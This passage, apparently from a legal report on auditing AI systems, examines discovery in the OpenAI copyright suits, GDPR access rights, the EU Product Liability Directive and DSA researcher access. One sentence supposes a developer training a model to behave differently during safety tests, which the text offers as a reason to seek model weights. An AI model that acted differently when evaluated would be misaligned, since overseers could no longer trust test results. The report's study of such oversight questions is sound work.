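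Timing also mattered when the authors asked for another year and a half of Meta's documents. They made the request 35 days before the end of fact discovery, the period for gathering factual evidence. The Northern District of California criticised them for waiting so long, since Meta probably could not produce the documents in time.

### How an inspection works

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang manages discovery in the New York lawsuits against OpenAI. Her *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025), which she signed in March of that year, sets out how the authors' side may inspect source code:

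1. **Who may enter.** The authors may send their outside lawyers and up to three outside experts. They must give five business days' notice and name everyone who will attend.
2. **The machine.** OpenAI provides a computer with no network connection, comparable to those its own staff use for working with code. It is normally at the offices of OpenAI or its lawyers.
3. **Search tools.** OpenAI loads the code in a searchable form. The authors may supply other licensed software seven days ahead, and OpenAI cannot unreasonably refuse to install it.
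4. **The room.** Visitors leave their phones, cameras and drives outside. OpenAI may watch them from outside the room, but only to prevent unauthorised copying.
5. **Notes.** Reviewers type their notes on another offline computer. They may record the names of functions and variables but may not copy a line of code. At the end of each day they copy the notes onto a drive, under supervision, and take them away.
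6. **Printouts.** Reviewers may ask for a reasonable number of pages, up to 50 consecutive ones. OpenAI has five business days to hand over three paper copies of any pages it does not object to.

Reviewers must lock up the printouts, and may quote code in an expert report or a sealed court filing. These terms are much better than the pen and paper that Cybergenetics offered in *Pickett*. The order sets no automatic $1 million penalty, although a judge can punish deliberate violations as contempt of court. But it gives reviewers no express right to run the code.

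The rules on experts could exclude many of the people best qualified to audit a frontier model. The authors' lawyers must check that an expert has never worked for OpenAI or a direct competitor, or consulted for a competitor. A competitor is any company that develops AI models, tools or services to sell or offer to the public. Someone who once tested a model for Google or Anthropic would fail this check. The lawyers can still propose that person if they name them and explain the problem, but OpenAI then has ten days to ask the judge to exclude the expert.

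Training data have separate protocols, largely based on those for code. The *Tremblay* protocol also used a secure room and an isolated computer, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). In a case against Anthropic, the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order re Inspection Data Protocol* (2025) added a directory briefly describing how the company had organised its data. Sterne Kessler describes a music case in which the developer let the record companies use Audible Magic, a program that recognises recordings.

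An inspection can go badly even with a protocol. The New York Times and other news organisations, suing as the News Plaintiffs (2026), complained that they had to fly lawyers and experts across the country to search training data in one room in San Francisco. They also said that they had nearly a dozen interruptions in the first week, and that OpenAI's engineers later erased the plaintiffs' programs and search results from one of the machines.

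### The order for 20 million conversations

The news organisations also wanted to know how often ChatGPT repeated their articles to its users, which they could learn only from output logs. They asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI proposed 20 million, which the news organisations accepted for the time being.

In October 2025 OpenAI offered instead to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. On 7 November Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. She concluded that a complete analysis also required the seemingly irrelevant conversations, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Nobody can calculate how often something happens from a file that contains only the cases where it did. A keyword search could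 also miss a copied passage that did not mention the newspaper.

OpenAI (2025) objected that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, even under a protective order. The concern is serious, since people tell ChatGPT private things. But Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the cases, upheld Wang's decision on 5 January 2026. He found her rulings "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. According to the news plaintiffs' later filing, he gave weight to users having voluntarily shared their conversations with OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. Wang had also ordered OpenAI to give the same logs to the author plaintiffs, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025).

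Wang's *Order* covered only consumer accounts. The news plaintiffs allege that OpenAI destroyed nearly all its logs from customers who connect their own software to its models, and said it did not control its business customers' logs. An auditor studying how companies use a model would therefore learn little from the sample.

The plaintiffs did not get usable data immediately after winning the order. According to their filing, OpenAI first delivered the logs in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool, around a thousand per conversation. Wang called these logs "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on 22 January 2026, a week before fact discovery ended.

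### Another 88 million conversations

That same month, the plaintiffs questioned Vincent Monaco, an employee OpenAI had chosen to testify on its behalf, about Project Giraffe. The project was OpenAI's internal work on regurgitation, which is when a model repeats its training text. After his testimony, the plaintiffs asked the court for another large collection of conversations.

On 9 March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million conversations from before it introduced a filter to block regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The order was short, with a fuller explanation to follow. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that it left the privacy conditions to a confidential settlement conference. The total matches the combined size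 of two collections in the news plaintiffs' filing, one of 78 million conversations and one of 10 million.

These logs are especially useful because they are old enough to show what the filter was meant to stop. They do not replace the 20 million logs, because they contain no conversations in which ChatGPT looked up articles online.

OpenAI told the plaintiffs in May that the 78 million conversations had been on the training-data inspection machine since April 2025. The plaintiffs had not recognised them there, and OpenAI had been arguing against producing them in the meantime. An auditor who wins access to a huge collection of files also needs a reliable list of its contents.

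### The sanctions dispute

In July 2026 the news plaintiffs asked the court to penalise OpenAI. They alleged that the company had said it could not search its training data and logs efficiently when it had already done so, and that it kept deleting conversations after Wang ordered it in May 2025 to preserve them. They also said it had replaced about a tenth of the sample of 20 million conversations, which left too few in which ChatGPT had searched the web.

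These are the plaintiffs' allegations, and much of the testimony behind them is blacked out. OpenAI replied that the plaintiffs were complaining about routine practices and had mischaracterised events, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). The motion was still pending in September, but Wang's *Opinion & Order* (2026) had already found that Monaco was not sufficiently prepared for his first deposition (questioning under oath before trial), and the plaintiffs questioned him again in April.

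The duty to preserve evidence is an advantage of this route, since a developer may otherwise delete its logs on a regular schedule. But the duty is temporary, and OpenAI's duty to keep saving new logs ended by agreement on 26 September 2025, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025).

### What the logs showed and where the cases stand

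OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim copies of the news plaintiffs' work in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs' own experts found similar or lower rates. In the authors' cases, OpenAI says no more than 0.00007 percent of conversations repeated text from their books, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026).

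If the 20 million conversations were a random sample, the true rate is plausibly about 15 to 36 copies per 20 million, which is still rare. The sample may not have been representative after the deletions and replacements, and this is a bigger source of uncertainty than chance. The count also excludes close paraphrases, which the news plaintiffs complain about too.

On 4 September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the news plaintiffs all asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. The main question is whether training on copyrighted text counts as fair use, which copyright law permits. The Class Plaintiffs (2026), who represent the authors, filed their own motion for partial summary judgment. The final replies were due on 6 November (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit*, 2026). At the start of November, the publishers were still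 waiting for a ruling (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

### Why X Corp. could not see OpenAI's source code

Elon Musk's companies X Corp. and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI, claiming that an exclusive deal to build ChatGPT into the iPhone unlawfully shut out competitors such as xAI's chatbot, Grok. They asked for OpenAI's source code to show that Apple could have integrated Grok or several chatbots at once.

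OpenAI had already supplied technical descriptions of the interfaces that connect its software to other programs. It also offered an agreement that neither side would rely on proprietary source code as evidence, or one ruling out arguments about technical infeasibility based on the code.

The Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026), dated 22 January, refused X Corp.'s request for OpenAI's code. The magistrate judge found the code irrelevant because he could not see how it would help show whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok. He also held that producing it would not be proportional even if it were relevant. He would order a party to produce such sensitive material only if the other side showed that it had first tried to get the information it needed in other ways. X Corp. had not shown this, and it still had plenty of time to gather evidence about feasibility by other means.

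An auditor's lawyers could meet this demand by building a record, first requesting design documents and test results, then questioning an engineer under oath and testing the public product. If a specific question remained, they could explain why they could answer it only by examining the code. Adams did something similar in his *Pickett* declaration, where he described exactly what he would look for.

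The Texas approach seems stricter than the one in New York, where Stein noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to order the least burdensome discovery possible. But the requests were very different. The news organisations were suing partly over ChatGPT's output, while X Corp. wanted a direct competitor's code to answer a question about Apple's phones. Neither ruling binds judges elsewhere.

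### Model weights and white-box testing

No court appears to have ordered a developer to hand over a frontier model's weights or let an opponent's expert test the model with white-box access. The closest order was against film studios suing a developer. In *Disney v. Midjourney*, Midjourney sought information about the studios' own use of AI. In June 2026 the court told the studios to produce documents "sufficient to show" any development or training of AI that made images or video for consumers featuring the works in the case, "including training datasets, datasources, or model weights", as quoted by Tushnet (2026) in *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*. A document describing a set of weights might satisfy the order, so it is not clear that Midjourney will receive the weights themselves.

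The news plaintiffs did have more access than an ordinary user. According to OpenAI's memorandum, their experts sent over 250 million prompts, used GPT models that were not public, and chose settings unavailable in the consumer version of ChatGPT. They recovered text from fewer than 2.6 percent of the works, and on average less than 4.4 percent of the text in each of those works. From OpenAI's description, this still appears to have been black-box testing, though on a scale few auditors could afford.

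Copyright plaintiffs may rarely need a model's weights. They can prove copying by finding a book in the training data, and prove repetition by comparing an output with the original. They would have a stronger argument for weights if a case depended on what a model had stored but rarely revealed. The Times came close to that question in February 2024, when it asked for documents showing to what extent OpenAI's models contained its articles. A plaintiff who claimed that a developer had trained a model to behave differently during safety tests would have an even stronger argument, because outputs alone might not settle the matter.

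### Lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users

The lawsuits that families and state attorneys general have brought since 2025 over harm to ChatGPT users are closer to a safety audit. If a plaintiff claims that a chatbot was defectively designed or that its maker failed to warn people, the relevant evidence includes internal safety tests, staff warnings and changes to the safeguards, but not the company's collection of pirated novels.

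Some evidence in these cases was obtained without discovery. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, parents quoted conversations they had found on the phone of their teenage son, who had died by suicide. Such logs can show what a chatbot told one person, but not how often it gave similar answers or what the company knew. To establish those things, the family would need internal documents and perhaps a sample like the one in New York. Conversations about suicide are far more sensitive than most, so a judge might prefer that the company run agreed searches and report only totals. Wang took a similar approach in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*, having OpenAI run keyword searches on two anonymised samples of five million rows each.

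The parents in *Raine* sued in a state court, where Rule 26 does not apply. California's own rule is worded more broadly and covers anything relevant to the subject of the lawsuit that is reasonably likely to lead to admissible evidence. State attorneys general who sue can use discovery like any other party, and many can also demand documents before suing.

### What limits this route

An auditor needs a plaintiff with a valid claim. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that a federal judge dismissed a suit against OpenAI by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet in November 2024 because they lacked standing, which requires a concrete injury that a court could remedy. A research group whose only complaint was that a model might be dangerous would almost certainly lack standing too.

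A plaintiff also needs a lot of money and patience. The news organisations first asked for OpenAI's records in February 2024, and by July 2026 the dispute over them had involved at least 14 motions, 11 hearings and six settlement conferences. Discovery had also given OpenAI information about the news organisations, including how the Times used OpenAI's models.

Some of the most interesting evidence remains out of reach because lawyers helped create it. In *Disney v. Midjourney*, the studios did not have to reveal the prompts they tried but left out of their complaint, since these were part of their preparation for the lawsuit. Tushnet, a law professor, worries that this makes it harder to find out how difficult it was to produce the infringing images. Wang denied, at least for now, a request for OpenAI's evaluations of regurgitation from after the news organisations sued. In a separate ruling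 in February 2026, the court protected OpenAI's communications with its lawyers, according to Sterne Kessler's *Privilege Preserved*. A developer that does its most candid testing at its lawyers' request may be able to withhold the results from everyone.

A settlement can end the search before a court rules on the findings. Anthropic settled a case brought by authors for $1.5 billion in September 2025, and the parties in the OpenAI cases could also settle. Wang's protective order lets recipients use protected material only for the lawsuit, which rules out publishing it. They must return or destroy the material within 60 days of the end of the case. Lawyers may keep archival copies of expert reports and court papers, but these remain confidential.

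### How sealed material can become public

Evidence is most likely to become public when a party files it with the court. The public has no general right to see what the parties exchange in discovery, but it has a right of access to documents that help a judge decide a case. In *Lugosch v. Pyramid* (2006), the federal appeals court for New York held that this right is strong for papers filed with a summary judgment motion. A judge can seal them only after making specific findings that justify doing so.

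Wang's protective order follows the same principle. If the authors want to file material that OpenAI has marked confidential, OpenAI has five business days to explain why the material should stay secret. The authors must also file a public copy with only the protected parts removed. They can challenge a confidentiality label at any time, and if a week of negotiation fails, the dispute goes to the court.

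A journalist or researcher can also apply to intervene in the lawsuit solely to unseal documents, as the *Miami Herald* reporter Julie Brown successfully did in *Brown v. Maxwell* (2019). ProPublica used a similar approach to make New York's DNA software public. The request is more likely to succeed if it names particular documents and explains why they no longer need to be secret, for instance because OpenAI has withdrawn the model.

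Courts sometimes reject weak claims of secrecy. In January 2025 the judge in *Kadrey* refused to seal Meta's internal discussions about using pirated books, because he thought the company was trying to avoid bad publicity rather than protect itself from competitors. The exact architecture of a current model would be much harder to unseal.

The summary judgment papers in the OpenAI cases are an obvious target for unsealing, since both sides have redacted large parts of them. Someone who wanted to know how OpenAI measured regurgitation could ask to unseal the Project Giraffe results and the expert reports on the chat logs, but leave the source code and the conversations sealed.

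## Access and evidence rights of individuals in Europe

Article 15 of the GDPR gives everyone a right to a copy of their personal data and, unlike American discovery, does not require a lawsuit. A company that has made certain kinds of automated decisions about someone must also give that person "meaningful information about the logic involved". A newer law, the revised Product Liability Directive, requires software makers to disclose evidence in some injury lawsuits.

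### The refused phone contract

The leading case on automated decisions is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile operator refused a woman known as CK a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her.

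The credit agency had given her only a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting" in it. The score showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment the operator had relied on. In 2019 a federal court found that the agency had broken the GDPR. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, then decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had supplied nothing new.

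CK sued again, and Vienna's administrative court appointed an expert to work out what the agency owed her. The expert's list had four items:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency gave her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the agency was telling the truth. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts, how much of this the GDPR required.

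### Why a formula is not enough

The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the agency had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and let her tell which of her data the agency used. A company cannot avoid this duty by pointing out that its system is complicated. The court reasoned that people need to know the reasons for an automated decision to effectively exercise their GDPR right to contest it.

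A complex formula does not meet this standard by itself, and neither does a detailed description of every step. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose an agency used this invented rule and required a score of 400:

score = 350 + 5 × (years at current address) − 80 × (unpaid bills)

Someone with four years at her address and no unpaid bills would score 370. The agency could tell her that she would have passed after ten years there. She could work this out herself from such a simple formula, but hardly anyone could do the same with Rotterdam's 500 decision trees.

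This kind of explanation is much more useful to the applicant than to an auditor. It shows that the agency considers length of residence, but not whether the rule excludes more immigrants than citizens or how often it excludes people who would have paid.

### Who decides on the trade secret

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The EU Court of Justice held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion because the interests must be weighed in each case.

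This puts individuals in a better position than requesters under Exemption 4 in the United States, which has no such balancing. But unlike with a typical protective order, a judge or official may be the only outsider who sees the secret material, and the staff of data protection authorities are bound by professional secrecy.

CK had a right to her own data and to the credit profile the agency had sent to the operator. She could also demand an explanation of why that profile differed from the favourable score the agency had shown her. The court did not endorse the expert's full list or discuss source code. It gave her no automatic right to the formula or other people's scores, and left the Vienna court to decide whether she should receive either.

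### Which decisions the right covers

The duty to explain the logic applies at least to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company that only calculates a score can also have this duty. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court of Justice held that a credit score counts as a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains.

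A company might try to escape the rule by having an employee approve each result. Uber argued, with limited success, in an Amsterdam court that human review took its decisions outside the rule. Four drivers had challenged the deactivation of their accounts after Uber's software flagged them for suspected fraud. According to Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human involvement for three of them, because it had not proved that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

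In a related case, six Uber drivers asked how the company's systems handled matching, pricing and ratings, and drivers for the ride-hailing company Ola brought a similar claim. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose specified personal data and meaningful information about some of their automated systems. These orders covered systems that managed the drivers' work, which brings them closer to an audit than CK's dispute over a single refusal.

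### Requests with another purpose

The drivers wanted evidence for disputes about their work, and European law has so far allowed access requests made for such purposes. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a patient could use Article 15 to get medical records for a possible malpractice claim, and that the patient did not have to give a reason.

In March 2026, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a company may refuse even a person's first request for their data if it can show that they made it only to create grounds for compensation under the GDPR (*A request for access to one's own personal data*, 2026). Evidence that the person has made many requests to different companies, each followed by a claim, can help to show this. In the case before the court, a man had subscribed to the newsletter of a German optician, Brillen Rottler, and asked for his data 13 days later. When the optician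 refused, he claimed at least €1,000 in compensation. The court also confirmed that people can claim damages for a breach of the access right if they prove that it harmed them.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws proposed in November 2025, would go further by allowing access requests only for data protection purposes, according to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour. Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposed changes to four past workplace cases, including those against Uber and Ola. Turki reports that they concluded workers would have found it harder to get the same results, because an employer could object that a worker was really gathering evidence for an employment dispute.

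The GDPR has not changed yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the member states agreed on their position in October 2026 and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, after which the two must negotiate. The final text could differ considerably from the Commission's proposal. The digital-rights network EDRi noted in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) that an early compromise among the member states had already dropped several of the proposed GDPR changes.

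### Evidence under the Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and expressly treats software as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December, which had left a one-day gap between the old and new rules.

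The directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to property, and loss of data. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, but property and data used only for professional purposes are excluded. CK could not have used the directive, since being refused a phone contract is none of these harms. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

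Article 9 sets out how a claimant gets evidence:

1. The claimant must already be seeking compensation in a national court. The directive leaves any national rules on disclosure before a lawsuit as they are.
2. The claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, which is less than proving it.
3. The court requires the defendant to disclose relevant evidence that it has, but only what is necessary and proportionate.
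4. If the evidence includes trade secrets, the court takes them into account and can order measures to keep them confidential.
5. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable way, if the cost and effort are proportionate.

The fifth step could matter a great deal for AI, because a company could otherwise give a claimant a huge volume of unlabelled logs. Defendants can also use the article to demand evidence from a claimant if they show that they need it.

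Article 10 still requires the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as Article 9 requires, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Once a defect is established and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.

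In very technical cases, the court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that each point to be presumed is likely but still faces excessive difficulty in proving it after disclosure. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it is unclear how many will meet the deadline. A directive does not bind private companies by itself, so a claimant in a country that is late could not rely directly on Article 9 against a developer. Judges there must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

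The AI Liability Directive, a companion law that the Commission proposed in 2022, would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems in fault-based claims. People could have applied for disclosure before suing if the company had refused their request. The directive could also have helped with harms that product liability does not cover, such as discrimination. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

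### A claim against a chatbot provider

Suppose a company releases a new chatbot in the EU in January 2027. A user asks it how much of a prescribed heart medicine to take, follows the answer and is hospitalized with an overdose.

A user who followed a chatbot's advice could start with a GDPR request for her conversations and any other data the provider had stored about her, such as saved preferences or safety flags. The provider would normally have a month to answer. The *Brillen Rottler* ruling should not stop her if she used the chatbot for an ordinary reason and not to set up a claim. She would probably not get an explanation of why the chatbot gave that advice, because she decided to follow it herself and a court would be unlikely to see an automated decision about her. An applicant whom a bank refused because of a chatbot's score would have a much stronger claim to an explanation.

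She could then sue under the national law that implements the directive. Her conversations, hospital records and a doctor's opinion that the dose was dangerous might well make the claim plausible. If they did, she could ask for the provider's safety tests on medical questions, the system prompt in use on that date and the provider's records of similar complaints.

| Material | GDPR access request | Disclosure under Article 9 |
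|---|---|---|
| Her own conversations | Yes | Yes |
| The system prompt and safety tests | No | Probably, if they concern medical advice |
| Other users' conversations | No | Perhaps totals or an anonymised sample |
| Model weights | No | Only if other evidence could not settle the question |

The provider might reply that it supplied information, not a defective product. The directive's preamble gives this some support, since it says that information, such as e-books, is not a product. But the preamble also lists AI systems as software, and the better view is that the claimant is complaining about the program that produced the answer. No court has yet decided the point under the new rules.

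If the provider refused a court order to disclose its safety tests, the court would presume that the chatbot was defective. The court could also presume that the defect caused the overdose, since an overdose is a typical result of bad dosing advice. The provider might still refuse, because it would usually lose much less by paying one injured user than by revealing how a flagship model works. It could also offer the user a settlement. The presumption therefore does more to compensate injured people than to inform auditors.

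An individual could generally publish her own conversations with the AI system, but a court could restrict the use of secret test results even after the case ended. Some findings might still become public because member states must publish final judgments from their appeal and supreme courts in these cases, and the Commission must collect them in a public database.

### Could many requests add up to an audit?

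A single response to a GDPR access request reveals little about a system, but an auditor could ask thousands of people to request their data and share the responses. In 2018 the German campaign OpenSCHUFA collected people's credit reports in this way so that journalists could analyse the scoring company SCHUFA.

The number of volunteers needed depends on what the auditor is looking for. To compare refusal rates p₁ and p₂ in two groups, with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the auditor needs roughly this many people in each group:

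n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If a lender refused 20 percent of men and 25 percent of women, n would be about 1,090 for each sex, or nearly 2,200 people in total. A well-known campaign group could plausibly recruit that many. Rare failures are much harder to find. In the New York lawsuits, OpenAI's expert found about one verbatim copy of a news article in every 830,000 conversations. An auditor would need about 2.5 million conversations, or 1,000 each from 2,500 volunteers, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one such case.

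Volunteers are also unrepresentative. People who were refused a loan are more likely to join than people who got one, so the refusal rate among volunteers would probably be too high. The comparison between men and women could be wrong too, if refused women were keener to take part than refused men. Recruiting people before they apply would reduce this problem but take longer.

Pooled answers are better for checking whether a company's explanations are true. If two people with the same relevant data receive different scores on the same day, the company's explanation is incomplete. CK's expert wanted the list of other people's scores for a similar reason. Volunteers could assemble such a list, and the company would have a weaker privacy objection because they would have agreed to share their data.

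A company might call a coordinated campaign abusive, but thousands of people who each ask one company about its treatment of them differ from the person in *Brillen Rottler*, who allegedly sought compensation from many companies. Even under the Commission's proposed restriction, they could argue that checking whether a company handles their data lawfully is a data protection purpose. This would be harder to argue if the auditor mainly wanted to measure the quality of a chatbot's medical advice.

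Volunteers can also take their results to a court or regulator with stronger powers. Booth (2026) reports in *Uber drivers launch European class action over 'soulless' and 'scary' AI algorithm* that Uber drivers launched a European class action in September 2026, claiming that the company's pay-setting system broke privacy law and pushed down their earnings. Volunteers could also complain to a data protection authority. The Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for letting software dismiss drivers, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026).

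## Researcher access under the EU's Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers the right to ask very large online platforms and search engines for data about their users, so researchers don't always have to recruit thousands of volunteers. These platforms and search engines are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as illegal content or harm to elections, fundamental rights or children. By mid-September 2026, almost a year after applications for non-public data opened, the authorities had not approved any.

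### Public and non-public data

Paragraph 12 of Article 40 covers data that is already publicly accessible on the service, such as public posts. Researchers need this access because they can't copy millions of posts by hand. Both academics and researchers at non-profit groups can use this route, according to the European Commission (2025). They apply directly to the company, which therefore controls the process. In the first year, researchers met inconsistent application forms, stalling and poor data, according to the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre.

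Paragraph 4 covers non-public data. Here a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator decides, and the one that matters is in the country where the company has its EU base. That is often Ireland, whose regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time of its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). Its page *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions. Applicants must:

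1. belong to a research organisation
2. be independent of commercial interests
3. disclose who is funding the research
4. be able to keep the data secure and confidential
5. show that the data and the period of access are necessary and proportionate
6. study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them
7. commit to publishing their results free of charge

A research organisation doesn't have to be a university, but its main goal must be research, or teaching that involves research, and it must be non-profit or have a recognised public-interest mission. A newspaper or commercial audit firm would therefore usually need an academic partner. The seventh condition requires researchers to commit to making their results publicly available for free, whereas a typical protective order restricts what experts can disclose.

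### An application step by step

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which supplements the DSA, sets out most of the procedure:

1. **Application.** The researcher applies through an online portal, either to the coordinator in their own country or to the one in the company's country. The home coordinator makes an initial assessment and passes it on.
2. **Vetting.** The coordinator in the company's country has 80 working days to decide. It can take longer if it gives reasons and a new date.
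3. **Reasoned request.** If the application succeeds, the coordinator sends the company a formal demand that says how and by when it must give access. It also publishes a summary on the portal.
4. **Changes.** Under the DSA itself, the company has 15 days to ask for an amendment. It may argue that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must propose another means of access or other data that would serve the same purpose. The coordinator has 15 days to respond.
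5. **Mediation.** A company that disagrees with the response has five working days to request mediation, which the coordinator can decline. The two sides have 20 working days to choose a mediator and begin, and then at most 40 more to reach agreement. The company pays. If they fail to agree, the coordinator's decision stands.
6. **Access.** The company may send the data to the researchers, or the coordinator may require a secure processing environment, where they analyse data they cannot take away. The operator of that environment must log their visits and provide enough computing power.

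If each of these steps took the maximum time, a researcher would wait nearly eight months, and a lawsuit could add to that. A company that thinks a researcher is not entitled to any data may have to appeal the reasoned request quickly under Irish broadcasting law, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

The rules are fairly generous to researchers on trade secrets. According to the regulation's preamble, commercial considerations are a reason to change how the company provides the data, for example by adding security measures, but not a ground for automatic refusal. A company could still use its right to propose "other data" and offer something less revealing, and the coordinator would have to judge whether the substitute was good enough.

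The company must also supply whatever researchers need to understand the data, such as codebooks and records of changes. It cannot stop them from using standard analytical tools unless the reasoned request includes that restriction.

### The rejected TikTok application

Catalina Goanta, a legal scholar, and Anda Iamnitchi, a computer scientist, applied with a colleague for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The team, based at two Dutch universities, wanted to study Romania's 2024 presidential election, in which hidden influencer marketing and paid live streams seemed to have unfairly boosted some candidates. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research interface did not reliably supply, and for non-public material, including posts users had reported and TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines.

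They applied through the Dutch coordinator. On 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later, the Irish one turned them down. As they explain in *If at first you don’t succeed*, the application failed five of the seven conditions:

| Condition | Problem |
|---|---|
| Research organisation | Their proof of affiliation was not in an official language of the Irish authority |
| Commercial independence | They had not said enough about it |
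| Security and confidentiality | They had not proved that they met the requirements |
| Necessity and proportionality | They had not sufficiently justified the data and time frames |
| Publication | They had not explained how they would publish results while protecting personal data |

The first problem was an oversight that a translator could fix, since all three applicants worked full time at universities. The others are more worrying for future applicants, because the team's security plans followed the standards of its successful grant applications and two members had taken part in a pilot project on Article 40. Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that an application is a legal procedure and that a university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff should help from the start. They also accepted some of the blame for applying before the regulators had published much guidance.

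Universities can learn to prepare better applications, but the problem with publication is harder to solve. A team that isn't allowed to share its data can't let other scientists check its analysis. The Irish regulator rejected the application before sending TikTok a request, so the case doesn't show how the regulator would handle a trade-secret objection.

### Has anyone obtained non-public data?

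Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media, and the topics included illegal content, advertising and AI features. A Commission official said at the time that nobody had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026).

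There appears to be no later public count of applications. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a talk given at a Hamburg conference on 16 September by Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS. She said that coordinators reviewed applications very closely, often over several rounds, and had approved none. In Germany, researchers withdrew six of the eight applications that the coordinator had received by the end of 2025, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

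Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), however, wrote on 4 September in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, was already using vetted access to investigate Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results. This is probably a mistake, or a loose way of saying that AlgorithmWatch had applied. Weller's statement came 12 days later, and AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes only a request, sent to the German coordinator in the week the rules took effect.

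AlgorithmWatch wanted to know how many people still visited websites after a search and how many stayed on Google to read the summary. This is a good use of Article 40, because only Google can count those visits across all its users, and the answer would show whether news sites were losing readers. But data that arrives a year later may describe a different product, since AlgorithmWatch noticed Google's summaries appearing less often for political searches within weeks of its first tests. The group had first tried to request data in February 2024, about chatbots and the European elections, and then waited 20 months for the procedure to open.

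### Enforcement against X

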